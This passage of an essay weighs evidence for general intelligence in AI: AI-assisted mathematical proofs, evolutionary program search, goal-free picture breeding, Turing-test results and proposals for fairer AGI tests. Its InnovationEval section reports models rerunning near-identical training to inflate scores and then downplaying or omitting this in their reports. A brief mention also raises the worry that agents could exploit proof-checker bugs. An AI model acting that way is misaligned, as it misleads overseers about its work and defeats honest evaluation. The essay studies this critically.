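Mathematics seems to meet both conditions. A student who knows only the mathematics of 1900 would find the theorems of 1990 harder to predict than those of 1910, but studying the work done in between would make the later ones easier to predict.

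Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can go on producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. They propose a measure called the bit-equivalent, which is the least information about its environment that an agent needs to earn an average reward of ρ:

B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with an expected reward of at least ρ

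- θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment.
- A is the agent's action.
- I(θ; A) is the mutual information between them, which measures how closely the choice of action depends on the facts.

An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its rewards at a steady rate. An environment of 1,024 slot machines is not open-ended, because 10 bits are enough to identify the best one. Even infinitely many slot machines don't qualify if their payouts are unrelated, because the bit-equivalent is then at most about 20 bits after a million rounds and 40 after a trillion.

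Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, which it adds to the reward while it is on. The values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so turning on an untested switch lowers the reward by 1 on average, but about 16% of switches have positive values. An agent that knew the values of 1,000 switches could earn about 83 points, and one that knew 2,000 could earn about 167. An agent can always increase its reward further, but only by learning the values of more switches.

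Their definition so far covers only simple environments, in which the reward depends on the current action and chance. It also takes the reward as given, so it can't be used to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing. Hughes and colleagues' definition needs no reward, but things that are of no use to anyone can meet it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Most of the evidence that AI can discover things comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

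The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. This matters because, with so many results, the models might have solved only the problems that suited them. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

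If the hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate can't be off by more than about 550.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his statement. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

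His main example concerns repeated roots. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which objects like polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument for that version relies on repeated roots, such as the root 2 of (x − 2)³. A root is repeated when the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the argument does not carry over directly. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to examine imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, which is √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links for a sum up to a million.

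Alpöge's timeline of the advances starts on 6 October with a related OpenAI announcement and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. So the work drew on another company's AI results as well as a century and a half of human mathematics.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. No person could have checked that much text in a day, but volunteers around the world checked the Lean code by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

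1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several independently written programs checked the proof, and two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

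One of those two programs was only a few months old. Its developer, Breitner, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the required proof, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

The checks settle whether the proof is correct, but they don't explain it. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dispatch, one expert said that Alpöge's outline read like the work of an insane person and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the proof is certainly novel, but people don't yet know how much they can learn from it.

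### Who made the discovery?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have achieved it alone. He adds that if AGI had arrived, it would not have needed a human guide. The facts support his claim that current AI needed help. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed when asked to resolve the hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine also thinks Alpöge's expertise was necessary.

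The second claim is weaker. Very few mathematicians could have proved the Riemann hypothesis even with Alpöge's guidance, but we don't conclude that the others lack general intelligence. Some of the recent results also had no human guide. Torres reports that Quanta found that most of 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that no human should get credit for the solution to Erdős's problem, although the model had used difficult mathematics that people had developed.

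People and a model also shared the work on two problems in computer science. In 3SUM, a program has to decide whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero, such as −7, 2 and 5. The textbook method takes about n² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths, a program has to find the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades, nobody had found a method with a lower exponent for either problem. Many computer scientists assumed that none existed, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

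An internal Anthropic model disproved the assumptions that 3SUM needs about n^2 steps and APSP about n^3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps. The result matters because it refutes the assumptions, rather than for any practical time savings.

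Both methods rely on a faster way to multiply two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product are needed. This multiplication technique modifies an old algorithm by Don Coppersmith so that it performs only the operations those entries require. Earlier researchers had shown that doing this multiplication fast enough would speed up 3SUM and shortest paths.

Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman, who wrote up the result, say they did not come up with the proof. These specialists checked the model's version by working through it and understanding the argument. They removed parts it had reinvented unnecessarily, added missing citations, eliminated its use of random choices, and proved a somewhat stronger result.

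But Vassilevska Williams had long believed that this approach would work. She and her student Shyan Akmal had tried it on several algebraic structures without success. After seeing the model's proof, Vassilevska Williams showed that public Claude models could have reached the result from Akmal's 2023 notes and two published papers, with two simple prompts, which shows how close people were. However, she already knew the answer when she chose the papers and wrote the prompts, and choosing the right old paper was much of what had been missing.

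### Evolving programs with a fixed network

Proofs are not the only discoveries that a computer can check. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs with the help of its Gemini language models. The user provides a starting program and a way to score it, and the system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a program from an archive, along with some others as inspiration.
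2. Show them to a language model and ask for an improvement.
3. Run the new program and score it.
4. Add it to the archive if it is good or differs usefully from the others.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method from 1969 needs 49. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known solution on about 75% and improved on it on about 20%.

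The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues also presented in May 2025, evolves the software around a language model. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible, so this system relies on tests. A coding agent looks at records of its failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and keeps it in an archive if it still works.

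Over 80 rounds, the agents' best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and trying several solutions before picking one. Some ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, so a search that kept only the current best agent would have discarded them. POET gained the same advantage by trying walkers on one another's obstacle courses.

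In both systems the weights of the language model stay fixed, so the network neither develops nor evolves. The programs evolve, and the network supplies the mutations. These are much better than random mutations, which nearly always break a program. Turing expected that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would do better than random mutation, and here a language model takes the experimenter's place. But the results got worse when the AlphaEvolve team removed the evolution and had the model keep working from the original program. They also got worse when the team used only a smaller language model.

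These results are therefore good evidence of what a network can achieve inside a search, but they don't show the network itself becoming more intelligent. The next network could be more intelligent if developers used the discoveries to build it. AlphaEvolve has already made a small contribution of this kind by speeding up a calculation in Gemini's training, which cut total training time by 1%.

A fixed test also limits how far such a search can go. Suppose a program of one million bits would get a perfect score. Then by Zhu and Van Roy's measure, an agent never needs more than a million bits of information to achieve it, so the process cannot be open-ended. The search would need new problems to continue, and people chose the problems in both of these systems.

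### Inventing a training method

Improving a network requires research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could do a whole research project. Their test, InnovationEval, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each, no internet access, and the task of inventing a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI, which runs the test, then compared their results with a method from a recent human-written paper that the models had not seen. In that method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

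GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and its version also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements due to luck, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above average and the best of 20 about 1.9. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also presented old ideas as new.

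Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were probably trained on the human paper, but neither matched it. Astra got the highest score of the models by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

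Owen and Bye compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, which is a harsh standard because many human projects with the same budget would have produced nothing. The comparison also covers only one project, and the models that had not seen the answer are older than those behind the autumn's proofs. But these points do not excuse the misleading reports, because an honest researcher whose method had failed would have said so.

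### Breeding pictures without a goal

Unlike InnovationEval, Earle and colleagues gave their models no goal. They let vision-language models, which can take in both images and text, use a copy of the picture-breeding website Picbreeder. Ten agents worked in parallel and shared an archive. In each session, an agent started from a random set of 15 pictures or from an earlier agent's picture. It chose which pictures to breed from for 20 generations, then published one with a title. The researchers had to make the sessions longer because the agents, when left to themselves, had published quickly and stopped.

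Earle and colleagues judged the human archive to be more evocative and more diverse. People took larger steps and ended with sharper pictures. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car. The models reached a similar car from an abstract bird, by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

The researchers also measured visual variety. They picked 100 pictures as different from one another as possible, then found how far every other picture was from the nearest of these. The largest such distance is high for a varied archive:

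| Who chose the pictures | Visual variety |
|---|---|
| Models with default settings | 0.614 |
| Random choice | 0.612 |
| Models, with a quarter of choices random | 0.638 |
| Models with a longer memory (10 steps) | 0.512 |
| Models with up to 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 |

By this measure, the default models produced no more variety than random choice. But they produced more pictures that resembled known objects, so their choices had some effect. Variety alone is a poor goal, because the archives with many personalities filled with noisy pictures of no recognizable object.

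The effect of the personalities suggests another explanation for the difference between people and models. Picbreeder had many visitors with different tastes, while the default experiment used one model in every role. A single person who bred thousands of pictures might also become repetitive. It would be fairer to compare one model with one person, or a crowd of people with a crowd of models from different companies.

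### Problems that people pose and problems that models choose

Two examples suggest that models may be able to solve a problem that somebody gives them but not to choose a good one. With the Riemann hypothesis, Riemann posed the problem, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude did much of the rest. Picbreeder also fits this pattern, and there the models had to decide for themselves what was worth making.

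InnovationEval suggests that the main limit on these models may be checking their progress rather than choosing what to look for. The models had a clear goal and a strong method to beat, but they still failed. They lacked an easy and reliable way to check their progress. Lean rejects an invalid proof however many times a model submits it, whereas a useless training method can get a good score by luck. AlphaEvolve, too, succeeded on problems where a program could score every attempt. Difficulty with checking would also explain how AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, as Kai Williams suggests might happen.

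Checking cannot explain everything, however. The physicist Matthew Schwartz and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that these connections were often correct but uninteresting at first, and that experts had to steer the work towards questions that mattered in each field. This is one scientist's experience, but it is what we would expect if choosing questions were a separate weakness.

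A small piece of evidence points the other way. Earlier in the year, Claude tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but produced a different result in number theory along the way. Anthropic says Claude offered to write this result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude had recognised that something it was not looking for might be worth publishing, though two of the company's mathematicians had to work out how the result related to earlier work.

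The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds, because solving a hard problem means posing many smaller ones. When Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, it in effect raised a new question, whether such a long chain would work, and the question turned out to be a good one. Models can evidently make fruitful choices when those choices can be judged by whether they help reach a distant goal. There is much less evidence that they can do so without such a goal.

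To test whether a model can choose worthwhile questions, researchers could ask it to propose its own theorems and prove them in Lean. Lean would check the proofs, so mathematicians would only have to judge which theorems were worth proving, without knowing which came from the model. They might still judge wrongly, since a question's importance can take decades to become clear. Testing a model trained only on text from before a past date avoids the wait, because we already know which questions turned out to matter.

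How much this counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. Few people ever pose a problem that other researchers take up, so a test based on ordinary human ability can't require it. But most people can tell when they have stopped learning from what they are doing and should try something else. The Picbreeder agents lacked this ability when they published early, as did the InnovationEval models that kept rerunning a failed method.

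## What tests would convince a sceptic

A supporter of AI could object that nobody demanded good taste in pictures until machines had met the older standards for intelligence. The objection has some historical support, because machines have passed several tests that people once thought required general intelligence.

### Chess and the Turing test

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess mattered much less in debates about intelligence, according to Scientific American. Hofstadter has argued that people call an ability mechanical once a machine has it, because they want humanity to remain special.

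Programs took longer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recounts that the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest of this kind, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks the contest mostly rewarded tricks. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he says programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

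Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and they analysed 1,023 games. These are the shares of games in which the judge took the machine for the human:

| System | Taken for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
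| Llama 3.1, without | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and writes very short replies. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that the judges could recognise a weak machine.

This check was necessary because a machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the human, which is more likely in a small or careless experiment. In a test of 20 games, a machine that won only six would pass, because six wins is not significantly below half by the usual standard. Here the judges did detect ELIZA, and they chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people it competed against, so GPT-4.5 clearly passed.

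It is less clear what the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed measures. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness to be human was that the witness didn't know something, so showing wide knowledge would count against a model. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not directly test intelligence.

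### When is it fair to raise the bar?

Asking for a harder test is fair if the critic can say what the old test missed and name a task that the machine should therefore fail. Chess meets this condition. Hofstadter guessed that playing it at the top level would require general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that he was wrong, since it couldn't hold a conversation or even play another board game.

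Philosophers were already objecting to the Turing test in the 1960s because people are too easily fooled, so nobody invented this objection to explain away GPT-4.5's result. An objection looks more like evasion if it appears only after a machine has passed, if most people would also fail the new standard, or if it predicts no failure that anyone could look for.

Enthusiasts also change the standard for AGI. Ng complains that businesses promising it within a few quarters usually rely on a much lower standard than the public has in mind.

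Sometimes the test is wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that six physics tests had marked as wrong. Only 12 contained a real physics error by the model. The rest came from problems such as ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Leading models' scores, which had been as low as 30%, rose to as high as 94% after the researchers fixed the questions. But an audit of only the answers marked wrong will rarely lower a score, so a fair audit should also check a sample of those marked right.

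### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to replace the yes-or-no question with levels. They rate a system separately on how many tasks it can do and on how well it does them:

- Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: better than 90% of skilled adults.
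- Virtuoso: better than 99%.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

The word "skilled" matters a lot. A system that translates Japanese better than the median adult has achieved very little, because the median adult knows no Japanese, but one that translates better than the median translator could do a translator's job.

A system counts as competent AGI when it reaches the second level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as judging its own work. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of the paper rated the systems of the time as emerging AGI, but that rating predates the models of autumn 2026. The levels also have no fixed list of tasks, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the range of tasks was wide enough.

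### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree on a list. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by that date:

| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
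| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The best people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident for the bet to make sense as a gamble. The rules allow some tailoring to each task but not ten completely separate systems. The suggested limit is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges decides.

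On 3 September 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results, Marcus wrote that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was his own view rather than a ruling by the judges. The autumn results are relevant mainly to the tasks about discovery and proof-checking. The discovery has to come with little or no human involvement, which seems to exclude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not the OpenAI results that came from single prompts. The judges would still have to decide whether any of those changed a whole field. Under a later proposed clarification of the proof task, the AI must correctly convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. If the papers were a random sample, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence that the AI succeeds on at least 86% of such papers (0.86^20 is about 5%).

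The bet's main strength is that a leading sceptic agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. But failure would be only weak evidence that a system lacks ordinary human ability. A system can miss only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, which hardly any person could do. The list has also been public for almost two years, so developers can train for it.

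In Ng's proposed test, a judge designs several days of work on a computer and reveals nothing about it beforehand. For example, the system might get training as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback as it goes. It passes if it does as well as a skilled professional. This tests learning as well as skill, but it covers only one job, so a system could pass because the judge happened to choose one that suited it.

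### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis proposed another test in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train an AI only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, he would call it AGI.

Success on this test would be hard to dismiss as memory, but Hassabis's colleague Tom Zahavy expects language models to fail. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too little data to find the theory as a pattern in observations and had to leap to new axioms. Zahavy thinks a model could derive the consequences of those axioms but could not come up with them.

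A model's failure to find general relativity would be much weaker evidence than success, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it. A model limited to old text also has much less to learn from. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens of English printed between 1700 and 1913. Qwen3, a modern model, was trained on more than 600 times as many.

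Researchers can't avoid this shortage by telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly related to the question.

Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. Michael Hla used only text from before 1900 and asked his model about observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. According to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it produced sentences that sounded like old physics but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were related, even though Hla had given it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, an important step towards general relativity.

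A larger model, Talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave it a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. It solved a few problems, far fewer than an otherwise identical model trained on web text. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

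That program is tiny, but it is unusually clean evidence of learning from the prompt, because books available in 1930 contain no Python. Levine and colleagues found that models of this kind improve slowly at the task as they get larger, so the small size of today's models trained on old text may explain much of their failure. Nobody has yet run Hassabis's test with a model as capable as the best modern ones.

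### How later knowledge gets in

Even old books can contaminate a test, because they may carry the wrong date or a modern introduction. An earlier version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the final version had learned some details of the Second World War. Later training also brought in modern ideas, because Levine and colleagues used a modern model to judge Talkie's answers.

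Luo and colleagues used two checks on their own model and others. The first measures how much a description of an event surprises a model:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2^−120, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. For the models trained on old text, surprise rose around the date their training text ended. For a modern model, it stayed roughly flat across three centuries.

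The second check is to question the model about each event. Under lenient marking, Talkie's answers showed knowledge of 0.9% of the later events, or about nine out of 1,025. A model trained on London texts up to 1875 showed no knowledge of later events, but under strict marking it also got every question about earlier events wrong. A low score on later events is therefore reassuring only if the model can answer questions about earlier ones.

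Luo and colleagues traced one leak in their model, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue. The catalogue dated a long-running series by its first year, so volumes from decades later got through the filter. Even with a leakage rate below 1%, a single misfiled article on relativity could ruin Hassabis's test.

### Building a fairer test

A test of general intelligence should begin with a claim that it could refute. For example, a developer might claim that a system, working alone, does at least as well as the median skilled adult in at least 90% of the fields of work done on a computer, both without practice and after ten hours of it. The claim should state how far the system can score below people and still count as equal, perhaps five points. Without such a limit, a small test would favour the machine, as in the Turing test with 20 games.

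The developer then has to hand over a fixed system, including the weights, the harness, the tools, the computing budget and any human help. The harness matters because the same network's score on ARC-AGI-3 can differ by tens of points between harnesses. Nobody should adjust the system for particular tasks after the handover, because the score would then partly measure the engineers' work.

The testers should choose the tasks only after the model's training is finished. An independent group could list several hundred fields, such as timetabling a small railway, reading knitting patterns or tracing a family through parish registers, and draw some at random. The developer would know the format but not the fields. This addresses the sceptic's suspicion that models improve only at what companies train them on.

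Testers can reduce contamination by writing new tasks after they receive the system and by keeping it off the internet. They can also invent the subject matter. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes a task in which a model has to discover made-up rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. The training data cannot contain these rules, although it may contain similar puzzles.

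Another common check is to reword a question and see whether the score falls, which might mean that the model had memorised the original. But a change of style alone may also lower the score. Luo and colleagues had a model rewrite everyday questions in the style of the 1800s while keeping the difficulty the same. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for the modern Qwen3-4B and rose from 36% to 40% for their own model. Testers should therefore also reword some questions that are certainly new to the model and compare the changes in score.

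People should take the test with the same instructions, tools, feedback and incentives as the network. Someone with pencil and paper can do far more mathematics than someone without, so "human level" means little unless the testers say which tools people had. Testing people also exposes broken tasks, since the marking may be at fault if no specialist can complete a task.

The testers should record scores throughout the ten hours, because the final score alone doesn't show how much the system learned. If a human beginner improves from 20% to 70%, a system that does the same has learned as much as the person, while one that goes from 68% to 70% already had the skill and learned very little. A second task from the same field would show whether the learning carries over. The testers should also run each trial several times, starting from a fresh copy of the system, since a system that succeeds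 once in five attempts is not ready to do the job.

Testers can find out which part of a system produced its score by removing its notes, tools or memory one at a time. They can also put a much weaker network into the same harness. If the score hardly falls with the weaker network, most of it came from the harness. The results of removing memory need careful interpretation, since people would also do badly if they forgot each step as they took it.

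Finally, both sides should write down beforehand how likely they think the system is to pass. Suppose a supporter gives it an 80% chance and a sceptic gives it 20%. If it passes, the result favours the supporter by four to one, and an observer who thought both equally likely to be right should now give the supporter 80%. If the sceptic had instead given it 70%, the same result would move the observer only to about 53%. The best test is therefore the one on which the two sides disagree most, which may not be the hardest.

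Checking written predictions has already corrected some people's memories of what was forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Marcus did well on a narrower question. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025. By his own account, none has managed any.

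Predictions also need clear scoring rules. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions on subjects from video to mathematics, half made with about 80% confidence and half with about 20%. One prediction about mathematics seemed to have come true but turned out to be ambiguous. The scoring also relied heavily on AI models, which a sceptic would not accept in a test of AI.

### Why breadth matters more than the number of tasks

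Suppose a system gets 90% on 100 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the margin of error is about 6 points. But tasks from the same field are usually not independent, because a system that cannot read one knitting pattern will probably fail at the next. The margin, at 95% confidence, is then

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r) / n )

- p is the score, here 0.9.
- n is the total number of tasks.
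- m is the number of tasks in each field.
- r is the correlation between results in the same field.

With r = 0.5, a system that fails one task has a 55% chance of failing another in the same field, compared with 10% if the tasks were independent. Different designs then give these margins:

| Fields | Tasks per field | Total tasks | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 7 |
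| 10 | 10 | 100 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4 |

With ten fields, writing 900 more tasks narrows the margin by only about one point. The extra tasks tell us more about the same ten fields and nothing about the others. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 70 fields, however many tasks each one had. (The formula is rough for high scores, since 90% plus 14 points is more than 100%. A better one gives a range from about 69% to 97% for the ten-field design.)

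All of this assumes that the testers drew the fields at random. If they chose fields where a program can easily check the answers, even a very small margin would apply only to fields of that kind.

An average can also hide weak fields, just as the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' test can hide a missing ability. The example claim is about the share of fields in which the system matches people, so the testers should count those fields. If they drew 100 fields, the system would have to match people in about 96 to show that it can do so in at least 90% of all fields. A system whose true share was exactly 90% would do that well only about 2% of the time.

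### Who should change their mind

If a system passed this test, anyone who denies that current networks are generally intelligent in the human-range sense would have to say what the claim left out. If it matched people on familiar benchmarks but in only half the hidden fields, Chen and colleagues could no longer say that it does "almost all" of what people can do.

Sutton and Silver should look at the learning curves. They would have to give up much of their argument if a system with fixed weights kept improving for as long as people did and started related tasks at a higher level. Ten hours is probably too short to convince them, so this part of the test should run for weeks. If the system stopped improving after a day while people kept improving, supporters of ordinary training should concede that notes are a poor substitute for lasting learning.

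The trials without tools or notes matter most for Marcus. The testers would have to include physical tasks as well as on-screen ones to test LeCun's objection. A fixed list of tasks can't settle much for Stanley, Lehman and Clune.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that human-like systems will make mistakes in more situations as the situations get more complex. Testers could gradually lengthen the tasks and see whether the machine's score falls much faster than people's. Steady scores would make the prediction less plausible, though they could not refute their theorem.

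Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any single total score, so to satisfy them, testers should publish the results for each field separately. If the machine did at least as well as people in every field, it would no longer matter how the fields were weighted.

None of these results would show whether a network can reach general intelligence by evolution. Examining the finished network cannot establish how it got its weights, so the developer would need a complete record showing that training started from random weights and used only mutation and selection. An existing language model improved with evolution strategies would not qualify.

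A pass would also be stronger evidence than a failure. If one network passed, it would show that a generally intelligent network can exist and that someone has a method for finding one. A failure would show only that the network tested had not reached general intelligence in that harness, and no number of failures could prove that every future network will fail.

A behavioural test cannot settle the dispute over Searle's Chinese Room, because his followers deny that correct answers show understanding. To learn how a system works, researchers have to examine its internal mechanism, as they did with the networks that learned clock arithmetic and Othello. Even that might not satisfy Searle's followers, because a complete account of the mechanism would just describe more symbols and rules.
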